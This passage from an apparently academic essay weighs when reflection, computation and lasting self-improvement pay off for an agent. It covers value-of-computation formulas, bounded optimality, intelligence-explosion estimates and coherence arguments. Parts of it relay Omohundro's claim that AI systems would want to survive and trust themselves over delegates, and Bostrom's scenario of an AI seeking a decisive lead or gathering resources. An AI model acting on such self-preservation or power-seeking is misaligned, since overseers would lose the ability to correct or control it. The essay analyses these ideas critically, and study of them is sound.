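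The theorem means that careful reflection on one's aims can be instrumentally useful, as can learning facts. This applies most clearly to agents whose aims are vague or complicated, as human aims often are. An agent whose only goal is to count grains of sand may have little to discover about what it values, though it could still find that some ways of counting are better than others. The theorem covers only reflection that makes an agent's existing commitments more precise, not experiences that replace them with new ones. An agent that expected such a replacement would have no reason, by its present values, to welcome the choices that followed.

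Reflection also takes time and effort. If each refinement takes the same amount and the expected gains shrink towards zero, London and Mohseni's rule is to continue as long as the next refinement is expected to be worth the time and effort. If even the first is not expected to be worth it, the agent should act on the values it has.

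## When further thinking is worth its cost

Good's theorem is about gathering facts an agent does not yet have. It does not cover the value of further thinking, because the ideal agent of probability theory never needs to think. Such an agent gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and never gives a statement a lower probability than something that implies it. It therefore knows everything that follows from its beliefs, a condition philosophers call logical omniscience. If Omohundro's chess robot were logically omniscient, it would know the best move in every position as soon as it knew the rules, so it would have no use for a better search algorithm.

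Real agents have to work things out, which takes time and effort. To explain when this is worthwhile, we need to treat the result of a calculation as something an agent can be unsure about beforehand, like the weather.

### Computation as information

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, describe a game in which somebody names a number and asks whether it is prime. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. A logically omniscient agent would always answer correctly, but a person without a computer would be sensible to pass on all but the easiest numbers.

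In another of their examples, a safe contains a secret that is worth $1 million to whoever learns it. The combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent can buy the first 20. These digits reduce the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. If the agent has time for 2^20 attempts (about a million), its chance of opening the safe rises from about one in a million to certainty, and the expected value of trying rises from about 95 cents to $1 million. The usual calculation still gives the digits no value, because learning them does not change how likely any possible secret is.

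Halpern and Pass deal with such cases by supposing that the agent chooses a program instead of an act. Its utility depends on what the program does and on the program's "complexity", which could be its running time, the memory it uses or the difficulty of finding it. The agent may be unsure how long a program will run, what answer it will give and whether the answer will be right. To represent these doubts, Halpern and Pass have to include states of the world that could not exist, such as one in which 91 is prime. (It is 7 × 13, but somebody who has not tried dividing by 7 may not know that.)

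An agent with doubts of this kind can learn from a calculation, or from a hint about how to calculate. The value of what it learns is

E[max_M EU(M | what the agent learns)] − max_M EU(M)

where M stands for any program the agent could run. This is the value of information again, with programs in place of acts.

The same formula can also be used to value a better method, and that value depends on which questions the agent expects to face. Suppose correctly saying whether a number is prime is worth 10, a pass is worth 1, and the agent must answer within a time limit. If the numbers are chosen at random from those below 2^40, nearly all of them will not be prime. The agent can then score close to 10 by always answering "not prime", so it would gain little from a perfect test. If half the numbers are prime, the agent can do little better than pass on the hard ones, and a perfect test is worth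 nearly 9 for each of those.

Faster hardware has the same sort of value. Halpern and Pass define it as the extra utility the agent could expect if its programs ran some number of times faster. With a computer 1,024 times faster, the agent at the safe could try 2^30 combinations instead of 2^20, which would raise its expected winnings from 95 cents to about $977. That gain is still far smaller than the gain from learning the 20 digits.

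### The value of a computation

The idea of weighing the benefits of further thought against the effort it takes is about as old as artificial intelligence. Good wrote in 1952 that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred", since better ones can take too much work. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the formal version to 1968, when Good proposed using it to control search in chess and James Matheson independently applied information value theory to decisions about what to compute. Good later distinguished "type I" rationality, which maximises expected utility, from "type II" rationality, which also takes into account the time and effort spent deliberating.

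Suppose an agent has an estimate μ_i of how good each of its options is. If it performs a computation c and then acts, the value of the computation is

VOC(c) = E[max_i μ_i after c] − max_i μ_i now − cost(c)

Say the chess robot rates a knight move at 10 and a bishop move at 9. If it thinks for another minute, its rating of the bishop move will change to 13 or to 5, with equal chance. It will play the bishop move if the rating rises to 13, and the knight move, still rated 10, if the rating falls to 5. On average its move will be worth 11.5, which is 1.5 more than if it moved now. The robot should think if using the minute sets it back by 1, and move at once if using the minute sets it back by 2.

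Now suppose that the bishop move starts at 4 and can only change to 0 or 8. The robot will play the knight move in either case, so thinking gains it nothing and it should not give up anything to do it. The bishop move's low starting rating doesn't by itself make thinking useless. If that rating could change from 4 to 14 or to −6, the robot would gain 2 on average by thinking, more than it gained when the two moves were nearly level.

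The value of thinking about one option also depends on what else is available. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a risky option is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5, and a steadier one is equally likely to be worth 1.75 or 0.25. The agent can give up 0.2 to learn the true worth of either. If it has no other good option and can check only once, it should check the risky one, which gains it 0.25 on average before subtracting the 0.2. Checking the steadier one would gain it nothing, because it would choose that option whatever it learned. If a third option is certain to be worth 1, however, checking the steadier option gains 0.375, while checking the risky one still gains 0.25.

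### When to stop

The formula assumes that the agent will act straight after the computation, but thoughts often help only in combination. Suppose the bishop move is rated 9 and the knight move 10, and each minute of thought raises or lowers the bishop move's rating by 1 with equal chance. After one minute the rating will be 10 or 8, which gives the robot no reason to prefer the bishop move, so the minute is worth nothing by itself. After two minutes there is a one in four chance that the rating will be 11. If the robot loses 0.05 for each minute it spends and has two to spare, it should think for one minute, and for another only if the rating has gone up. On average, this plan gains 0.25 from choosing a better move and loses 0.075 from the time spent.

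*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the fuller definition that such cases require. The value of a computation is the expected improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The agent stops when no computation has a positive value. Hay and colleagues prove that the simpler one-step formula can make an agent stop too early, but never too late.

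One-step reasoning can still work well. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used it in an Othello-playing program that examined positions in order of their estimated value to the decision. They acknowledged that the one-step assumption is untenable in general, but their program soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

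Hay and colleagues show that the number of computations an agent should expect to perform, on average, is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If the robot would gain 1.5 by learning exactly how good both moves are, and each computation costs 0.1, it should expect to perform at most 15.

In an individual case, an agent may deliberate much longer than it does on average. Suppose it can choose between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. It can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, at a small cost each time. If the simulations produce equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent has the same reason to continue as it had at first, because past costs make no difference. There is always some chance that this will happen again, so even an agent that makes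 no mistakes can incur a total cost greater than the decision was worth. However, very long deliberations are very unlikely, and the agent is certain to stop eventually.

There is sometimes a firm limit on how many simulations are worth running. Hay and colleagues prove one for when an agent is choosing between an option that succeeds with known probability λ and an option whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. If a success is worth 1 and each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by c, the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. When c is 0.01, that allows 22 simulations if the known option works half the time, 6 if it works 90 per cent of the time, and 1 if it works 95 per cent of the time, so an agent that already has a very good option has little reason to study the alternatives.

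Halpern and Pass use this point to explain some apparent biases in human judgment. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older professors who already had a plan switched to a new one much less often than new professors chose one. An older professor who was fairly happy with their plan could reasonably decide that comparing plans was not worth the trouble, whereas a new professor had to choose something. Similarly, a person who finds it slightly tiring to absorb evidence will stop reading once they are confident enough. Two people with slightly different starting opinions can then read the same series of reports, stop at different places and reach opposite conclusions.

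### Deciding whether to think

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation, and it may not be worth the effort either. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the resulting regress with saving for retirement. Before deciding how much to save, you could decide whether to build a spreadsheet or follow a rule of thumb. Before that, you could consider how best to choose between those methods, and so on without end, because the argument for considering each stage applies equally to the next.

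Several theorists have tried to follow the regress to its end. Barton Lipman proved that the series of problems approaches a limit that includes every way of acting and deliberating open to the agent, though typically only after an uncountable number of stages. Philippe Mongin found that one such problem has a solution only if the agent's procedure produces the same act whatever the facts are, which would usually be foolish. Thorstad also doubts that agents with limited powers face infinite problems of this kind, because each further stage takes much more effort than the last and the benefits soon dwindle.

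Jon Elster's answer was to stop at some stage and do something good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Somebody who books a hotel room this way might look through the list until she finds one that costs less than $150, has three stars, includes breakfast and is within five miles of her conference. Thorstad objects that satisficing does not end the regress, because she could also deliberate about where to set these standards, when to lower them and in what order to look at the hotels. His objection is logically correct, but in practice people end the regress by acting on habits and rules that they did not choose by deliberation, or chose long ago.

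Such rules lead to mistakes. The woman who satisfices will pass over an excellent $100 room that is six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for $149. Simon would have called her booking rational because she reached it by a sensible procedure. Thorstad judges the procedure and the act separately. On his view, she was right to satisfice, since comparing every hotel would have taken too long, but she booked the wrong room. His description seems clearer, and it bears on the first premise of the argument for cognitive enhancement, because it implies that an agent can know its methods will lead to errors and still have no reason to change them, when better methods would take more effort than avoiding the errors is worth.

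People seem to weigh, at least roughly, whether further thinking is worth the effort. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many intelligent people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Thorstad reviews evidence that they are not simply careless, since they take longer and feel less sure than they do with versions of the puzzle that contain no trap. He suggests that checking every quick answer would waste a great deal of effort, so a well-run mind will leave some wrong answers uncorrected.

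### The best program for a given machine

Computer scientists avoid the regress differently, by not requiring the agent to decide whether further thinking is worth its cost. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, begin by rejecting several other ideals. A perfectly rational agent would always choose the best action without taking any time to think, so it can exist only in the simplest environments. A chess program could be certain to find the right move eventually, but it might take 10^50 times too long. A program that always chose the best sequence of computations would face the regress, since choosing the sequence is often harder than choosing the move.

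Their own ideal, bounded optimality, applies to programs rather than acts or thoughts. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Such a program may include some reasoning about how long to reason, or may consist entirely of fixed rules. Many chess programs, for example, search one move deep, then two, then three, so they have a reasonable answer whenever time runs out and don't have to calculate the best depth in advance.

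Someone or something still has to work to find the program, but a designer needs to do this only once, like Omohundro's robot when it improves its search algorithm. The next section covers how much future use would justify that work.

Bounded optimality also clarifies what an agent could want to improve. An agent that already has the best program for its machine and environment has nothing to gain from a new one, but it may still have a reason to get a faster machine. The old program may then no longer be the best, which gives the agent a reason to look for a new program too. Omohundro's robot has reason to rewrite its search algorithm only because its designers, like all designers so far, did not find the best one.

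### What learning and brains cost animals

Animals provide evidence that cognition has disadvantages in practice as well as in theory. Bostrom illustrated this with the sea squirt, but the example is weaker than it looks. The larva loses much of its small nervous system, which is suited to swimming, during a metamorphosis that rebuilds most of its body. The adult grows a new ganglion, suited to staying in one place, that helps control its feeding and reflexes. Sea squirts also don't choose this change, so the example at best illustrates what natural selection favours.

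Breeding experiments are better evidence, because researchers change a cognitive ability and see what else changes. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies lay eggs on two fruit-flavoured foods, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered both foods without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the food that had not contained it. Flies that remembered the taste therefore left more descendants. After about 15 generations, the selected populations were markedly better at avoiding the food that had been bitter.

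In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki reported that when food was scarce, larvae from the selected populations competed less well than larvae from control populations. The larvae were not using the learning ability that the experiment had selected for, so having it put them at a disadvantage even when they didn't use it. In later work, Mery and Kawecki found that using the ability also did harm, since flies that had just formed long-term memories were less able to survive without water.

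*Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs and Benefits of Evolving a Larger Brain* (Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which guppies were bred for large or small brains relative to body size. After two generations, brain size differed by about 9 per cent between the large-brained and small-brained lines. Large-brained females did better in a numerical learning test, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced about 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood.

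These experiments support the claim that a better mind can leave an animal with less of something else it needs, but they provide little evidence about how much other agents would lose. A guppy has to build its brain from food it could have used for eggs, while a software agent can copy an improved algorithm using almost no resources. The distinction between the two kinds of resource use in fruit flies also applies to machines. An agent uses resources for some abilities only when it exercises them, such as running a long calculation, and for others all the time, such as keeping a large memory powered.

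### Longer reasoning in language models

Language models allow a more direct test. Many write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers can lengthen or shorten it without changing the model. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues lengthened it by adding the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, which often led it to check its work. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 per cent, a gain of only two right answers on 30 questions. Adding the word more times eventually stopped helping, and it sometimes sent the model into repetitive loops.

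More reasoning can also make answers worse. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues designed tasks to find out when this happens. In one task, models had to count a few objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a question that also contained irrelevant details about probabilities. Some models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant numbers. In another task, models had to predict students' grades. With longer reasoning, some gave less weight to hours of study, which predicted grades well, and more to features that predicted them poorly. Showing the models worked examples largely corrected this mistake. Because the researchers were looking for tasks on which longer reasoning did harm, their results do not show how common such tasks are.

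According to the formula for the value of computation, further thinking can waste effort, but it can never be expected to make the decision itself worse. The formula assumes that the agent's later estimates are at least as trustworthy as its earlier ones, and Good's theorem makes the same assumption about learning. A model that replaces a correct count with a wrong one after further reasoning violates this assumption. Such an agent has reason to stop early even if computing is free.

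Michael Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it*, found that when the same model attempted the same question several times, its shortest chain of reasoning was up to 34.5 per cent more accurate than its longest. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, because a model that has gone wrong early may write more while it tries to recover. The finding is useful whatever the cause, because it suggests a simple way to save computation. The researchers ran several attempts at once, stopped them all as soon as the first few had finished, and took the most common answer among those. This was at least as accurate as a vote among all the completed attempts, and it used less computation. The rule doesn't require an estimate of the value of further reasoning, so it also avoids the regress.

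## How deadlines and the size of a goal set the value of lasting improvement

An agent that works on lasting improvement achieves less now so that it can achieve more later. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, cannot play while it is rewriting its search algorithm. How much an agent should invest in improvement depends mainly on how fast it can improve and how much it will use the result.

### A model of self-improvement

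Suppose an agent has to produce as much of something as it can before a deadline. At first it can produce 1 unit a day. At any time it can either produce or improve itself, and while it is improving, the amount it can produce per day grows by 10 per cent a day, compounding continuously. The numbers are illustrative.

If the agent has T days and spends the first s of them improving itself, it will produce

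Q(s) = e^(0.1s) × (T − s)

An agent that spends another day improving itself loses that day's production but produces about 10 per cent more on every remaining day. This is worthwhile while more than 10 days remain, so the best time to stop improving is 10 days before the deadline. The agent's current ability doesn't affect when it should stop, because the loss and the gain are both proportional to that ability.

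An agent with a 5-day task should therefore not improve itself. If it spent the first day on improvement, it would produce about 4.4 units instead of 5. With 100 days and no limit on its ability, it should improve itself for 90 days, after which it would produce about 81,000 units. That figure is unrealistic because it assumes steady compound growth for so long. If the agent's ability can grow only tenfold, it will reach that limit in about 23 days and produce about 770 units in the remaining 77, compared with 100 if it had never improved.

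| Days available | Output without improving | Best output with no ceiling | Best output with a tenfold ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 (no days improving) | 5 (no days improving) |
| 20 | 20 | 27 (10 days) | 27 (10 days) |
| 50 | 50 | 546 (40 days) | 270 (23 days) |
| 100 | 100 | 81,000 (90 days) | 770 (23 days) |

If there were no deadline and no ceiling, the agent would keep improving itself forever and never produce anything, because one more day of improvement would always seem worthwhile.

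If growth slows, the agent should stop improving itself sooner. In general, it should stop when the number of days left equals 1 divided by the current daily growth rate, which is 10 days at 10 per cent and 50 days at 2 per cent. Suppose each day of improvement adds a fixed 0.1 units to daily production rather than 10 per cent. An agent with 100 days should then improve itself for 45 days instead of 90, and will produce about 300 units.

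Gains from self-improvement can also shrink so quickly that their total stays small. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the example of a system that improves itself endlessly but never more than doubles its intelligence, because each gain is half the one before. Suppose each round of improvement takes 10 days, and the first raises the agent's output from 1 unit a day to 1.5, the second to 1.75, and so on. An agent with 100 days should complete two rounds and work for the remaining 80 days, producing 140 units. A third round would reduce its total to about 131.

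Impatience has a similar effect. In discussing technology, Bostrom mentions that a very high discount rate strongly discourages investment. In the original model, if the agent cares 5 per cent less about output for each day it has to wait, it should stop improving about 14 days before the deadline instead of 10. At 10 per cent, it should never start, however distant the deadline. A constant daily risk of being switched off has the same effect, because the agent might not survive to use what it has learned.

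An improvement can remain useful long after the current task ends. An agent that expects a new 5-day task every week for years may do well to neglect the first few and improve itself instead. More than one agent can also use the same improvement. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent work on a 5-day task, each producing 1 unit a day, and one of them spends the first day finding a way to raise output by 10 per cent that the others can copy. That copy loses 1 unit, and together they gain 400 over the next four days. A short deadline is therefore a much weaker reason against improvement when the job is very large.

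### The quart of milk and the 32 paperclips

Some goals require a fixed amount of work that the agent wants to finish as soon as possible. In the model, such an agent should improve itself until it could finish the work in 10 days, or start work immediately if it already could. If it has 100 units to produce, it should improve for 23 days and then work for 10, finishing in 33 days instead of 100.

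Gallow's agent only has to fetch milk, which is a very small job. If the trip takes half an hour, an improvement is worth making only if it takes less time than it saves on that trip. A course of study that doubled the agent's intelligence would take too long, but looking up which shop is open might save time. The example is therefore a stronger argument against slow, lasting improvements than against gathering information.

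Gallow does not use the example to refute Bostrom. He proves that if two acts in a one-off decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires would favour the first and infinitely many would favour the second. He points out that this result does not count against Bostrom's thesis, which is only about what agents are likely to do.

Bostrom uses another apparently small goal to argue in the opposite direction. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check would be much less useful than the last, but the agent would continue as long as no alternative had a higher expected utility. Bostrom's point was about acquiring resources, but it extends to cognitive enhancement, since better sensors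 and sounder reasoning would make the checks more reliable.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and each check finds and corrects nine-tenths of the faults that earlier checks missed. The first check raises the agent's chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the agent would accept a chance of success 0.05 points lower to avoid the effort of a check, it will stop after two. If it doesn't mind the effort at all, it has no reason to stop.

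The two examples differ in what the agent gives up by continuing. Until the milk arrives, every minute of delay makes the outcome worse by the agent's own standards. After that, the milk agent also has nothing better to do, and might as well check that the carton holds a full quart. The paperclip agent would soon stop checking if it had even a slight preference for saving electricity. Bostrom's example shows that a small goal does not guarantee modest behaviour, but it depends on an agent that has no other use for its time and no objection to using resources, which is hardly ever true of people.

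Bostrom also considers an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. He argues that it might still gather resources from elsewhere to build computers that work out better ways of using the planet's own resources. He expects advanced technology to keep making resources easier to acquire, so the agent might keep gathering them even though each further gain was very small.

### Advisers, tools and delegates

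An agent that lacks the time to become more intelligent may be able to use somebody else's intelligence. Suppose the agent in the model can hand its work to an expert who produces 10 units a day and keeps 4. With a 5-day deadline, the agent will get 30 units without having to learn anything, compared with 5 if it does the work itself.

With 100 days, the expert would produce 600 units, fewer than the 770 the agent could produce by improving itself first. The agent would do better still by having the expert work during the 23 days of self-improvement and then taking over, for a total of about 908. A delegate can therefore make self-improvement unnecessary for a short job but more attractive for a long one, since the work continues while the agent learns.

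The agent has to consider whether the expert will do what it wants. If the worst he can do is keep everything he produces, the agent with the 5-day deadline should hire him even if there is only a one in five chance he is honest, because it can still expect 6 units. It should be much more careful with a delegate who could empty its bank account or rewrite its code.

Omohundro thought that AI systems might protect their goals by making copies of themselves or creating "proxy agents" to pursue the same goals. He still expected them to want to survive, because a system would be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. This also gives an agent a reason to prefer its own intelligence to a delegate's, even if the delegate is a more capable successor that the agent built itself.

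An agent needs little trust in advice that it can test. Someone who is given the combination to a safe can try it. Advice about how to invest for the next thirty years is much harder to test, so the agent needs enough knowledge to tell good advisers from bad ones. Bostrom's exception for agents with reliable expert advice therefore covers fewer cases than it seems to, because an agent may need some intelligence to find out that the advice is reliable.

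### Becoming the first superintelligence

Bostrom describes a special case in which an agent has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence. He argues that a superintelligence with no serious rivals could colonise space using self-reproducing probes, with little more effort than it takes to build and launch the first successful one. Omohundro also noted a first-mover advantage, since an agent that acquires resources early can use them for longer and keep them from others.

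The prospect of a decisive lead can make enhancement attractive even if success is unlikely. Suppose an agent could either produce 100 units by ordinary work or give that up for a 1 per cent chance of a lead that would let it produce a million. If it values every unit equally, the gamble is worth 10,000 units. An agent that wanted only 100 units would be foolish to take the gamble, and an agent that cared much less about the millionth unit than the first might be too.

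The value of self-improvement also depends on an agent's rivals. Bostrom acknowledges that a late starter's competitors may already have secured all the resources within reach. He adds that an agent unsure whether other superintelligences exist faces strategic complications that nobody yet fully understands. His special case also assumes that an agent could improve itself far enough, and fast enough, to get a lead that would give it near-absolute power. A later section covers how many agents would want such power if they could have it.

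### Whether improvement feeds on itself

I. J. Good, who also proved the theorem about free information, gave the classic argument that it could. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

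In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the proportionality thesis as the argument's most important assumption. It holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggested several ways it might fail. For example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might allow only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total increase would then never exceed about 21 per cent.

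Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* expresses the same issue as a relation between two quantities:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) considers a system whose optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, as in the model above. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth approaches a constant rate. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and intelligence would become infinite after 18 months if nothing intervened.

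Benthall also argues that recalcitrance is high for prediction, which nearly every other ability depends on. An agent can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, by starting with better prior probabilities, or by getting better data. Its calculations can't become more than perfectly accurate, or faster than its hardware allows. He thinks an agent has no intelligent way to improve its prior probabilities by itself, since by definition they contain whatever it has not learned from data. It has to interact with the world to get better data.

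This shows that an agent could not keep becoming more intelligent just by rewriting its software, but it may be able to improve a great deal before it reaches the limits. An agent that can buy computers and run experiments is much less restricted. The point about prior probabilities applies fully only to an agent that has already worked out everything its beliefs imply. A real agent can think of a hypothesis it had overlooked and find that it fits the old data better. Benthall says his argument is not decisive.

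In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues more broadly for diminishing returns to research. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad uses this history to argue against Bostrom's scenario of falling recalcitrance, which was based on the assumption that computing had advanced at about that pace with roughly constant effort.

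Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. If an agent can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as it likes but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Physical limits and shortages of materials may also slow improvement. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

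The last of these arguments depends on the choice of scale. An extra 400 points on the usual chess rating scale multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is also exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had already noted that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure. The value of an improvement to an agent depends on how much it adds to the agent's own goal. Once the chess robot wins nearly every game, playing better will gain it very little, whichever scale is used, though playing faster would let it fit in more games.

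Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and there is now a good candidate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimates how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that AI models can complete half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that this task length has doubled every four to seven months for the best models on software and research tasks. However, developers also used much more computing power over this period, so the trend does not show that AI could keep up the pace by improving itself.

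Chalmers replied to worries about diminishing returns that the proportionality thesis need not hold for ever, since a hundred sufficiently large steps, say, might be enough to reach superintelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who argues only that growth must eventually stop. Thorstad answers that defenders of the thesis still need evidence that it would hold for that long. Chalmers had pointed to the large difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design, but that is a single comparison from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained.

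Economists have since studied whether a growing supply of AI researchers could make up for ideas becoming harder to find. The key quantity is the return to research effort, r, roughly the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half.

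There may well be other bottlenecks. Tadepalli models research as many different tasks, none of which can fully replace another. If AI systems become more efficient but cannot do certain tasks, the speed at which humans do those tasks will limit the research. If AI systems can do more kinds of task but do not become more efficient, they must divide a fixed supply of computing power among more tasks. Acceleration therefore continues only if the returns are above 1 for both efficiency and the range of tasks. He estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks, with wide margins of error, and both were above 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations.

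Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the answer depends largely on whether more thinking can replace experiments. If it mostly cannot, better software alone would not cause an explosion unless human researchers could have caused one without AI.

An explosion could also be large without continuing indefinitely. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth accelerates while AI takes over more of the work and shortens the time between generations. Growth then settles at a fast but constant rate and eventually reaches a limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that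 it would compress more than ten years into that time.

Even three years of progress in a single year might give an agent a decisive lead if no other agent benefited. But these estimates are for AI research as a whole, and an agent gains a lead only if it improves faster than its rivals. If they can copy its discoveries or make their own, all of them may become far more capable without any getting ahead. An agent with a long future and much to do could still have good reason to improve itself, as the agent in the model does when its ability grows only linearly, but it would not have the special reason that Bostrom described.

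## Whether an agent has reason to remove its own inconsistencies

An agent can also try to make better decisions by becoming more coherent, which requires neither new facts nor faster hardware. The two usual arguments for doing so, one about beliefs and one about preferences, each describe an incoherent agent that accepts a series of deals that all look good to it but together are certain to leave it worse off.

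### Dutch books and money pumps

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a man is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident that it will not. A ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains is worth 0.60 to him, and so is a ticket that pays 1.00 if it does not. A bookmaker sells him both for 1.20. Exactly one will pay, so he gets back 1.00 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If he were only 40 per cent confident of each, the bookmaker could buy the same two tickets from him for 0.80 and collect 1.00.

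The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bookmaker can arrange a combination of bets that is certain to lose money for anyone whose probabilities are incoherent, and for nobody else. Coherent people are safe because, at their own prices, they expect zero profit from every bet, and therefore from every combination of bets. A combination that was certain to lose would have a negative expected profit, so there cannot be one.

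A money pump exploits preferences in a similar way. In an example from Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose it will pay $10 for each move to a city it prefers. Starting in Chicago, it pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, where it is $30 poorer and still prefers New York. Other agents could profit by selling it the tickets, but Omohundro points out that it could also drive around in circles by itself, wasting time and energy.

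An agent that foresaw where the three trips lead might stay at home, but it would still lose money on a different series of offers. Suppose it can first go to Memphis for $5. If it declines, it can go to New York for free, and if it declines that too, it can choose between free trips to Chicago and Memphis. The agent knows that it would choose Chicago at the last stage, so it would accept New York at the second, since it prefers New York to Chicago. Its first choice is therefore between Memphis for $5 and New York for free, and it pays the $5, even though it knew about every offer from the start and could have gone to Memphis for free by declining the first two.

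### From self-inspection to expected utility

Omohundro thought that competition already makes agents more rational, because rivals look for irrational behaviour they can profit from. But competition pushes agents to fix only the faults that rivals are exploiting now. An AI that examined its own structure would consider every way it might lose, including ways nobody had yet discovered, and would remove each fault unless that took too many resources. Omohundro concluded that, in the limit, such an AI would behave as a "rational economic agent", which maximises expected utility.

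This conclusion conflicts with the exception that Bostrom made for agents that meet no clever bookmaker or never bet. But refusing to bet is hard, since many ordinary decisions have the structure of bets. Suppose a farmer is 60 per cent confident of a wet summer and 60 per cent confident of a dry one. Drains would save her 1.00 in a wet summer, irrigation would save her 1.00 in a dry one, and each costs 0.55. She buys both, so she spends 1.10 to save 1.00 without meeting a bookmaker.

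But the example also supports Bostrom, because the loss is small and depends on the prices. If drains and irrigation cost 0.30 each, she would be right to buy both. If they cost 0.70 each, she would buy neither, and her incoherence would do no harm. She might also notice the problem when she saw the two bills side by side. It makes sense for her to check the beliefs behind large or frequent decisions, but not to check all her beliefs, because even 20 yes-or-no questions have more than a million combinations of answers. A system that strangers can question as often as they like is at greater risk, because they can search for an inconsistency to exploit.

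Removing an inconsistency can also require an agent to give up a preference. Omohundro's traveller has to abandon at least one of its three. If it comes to prefer Memphis to Chicago, it will pay to go from Chicago to Memphis, which by its present preferences means paying to be worse off. The money pump gives the traveller a reason to change a preference but doesn't determine which one.

### What the theorems prove

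Even if an agent removed every fault that could lead to a guaranteed loss, it might not become an expected utility maximiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that it would. He described a large family of "coherence theorems", according to which we can view anyone who doesn't needlessly harm their own interests as coherent in some respect. He found it significant that so many different results point towards expected utility.

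The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) replied to this argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. He reviewed the results that people usually cite and found that none proves the claim the argument needs, that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

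| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | A link between breaking the axioms and losing anything |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | The same link |
| Dutch book theorem | An agent is open to a guaranteed loss if and only if its probabilities are incoherent | Any constraint on preferences |
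| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, or link to losses |
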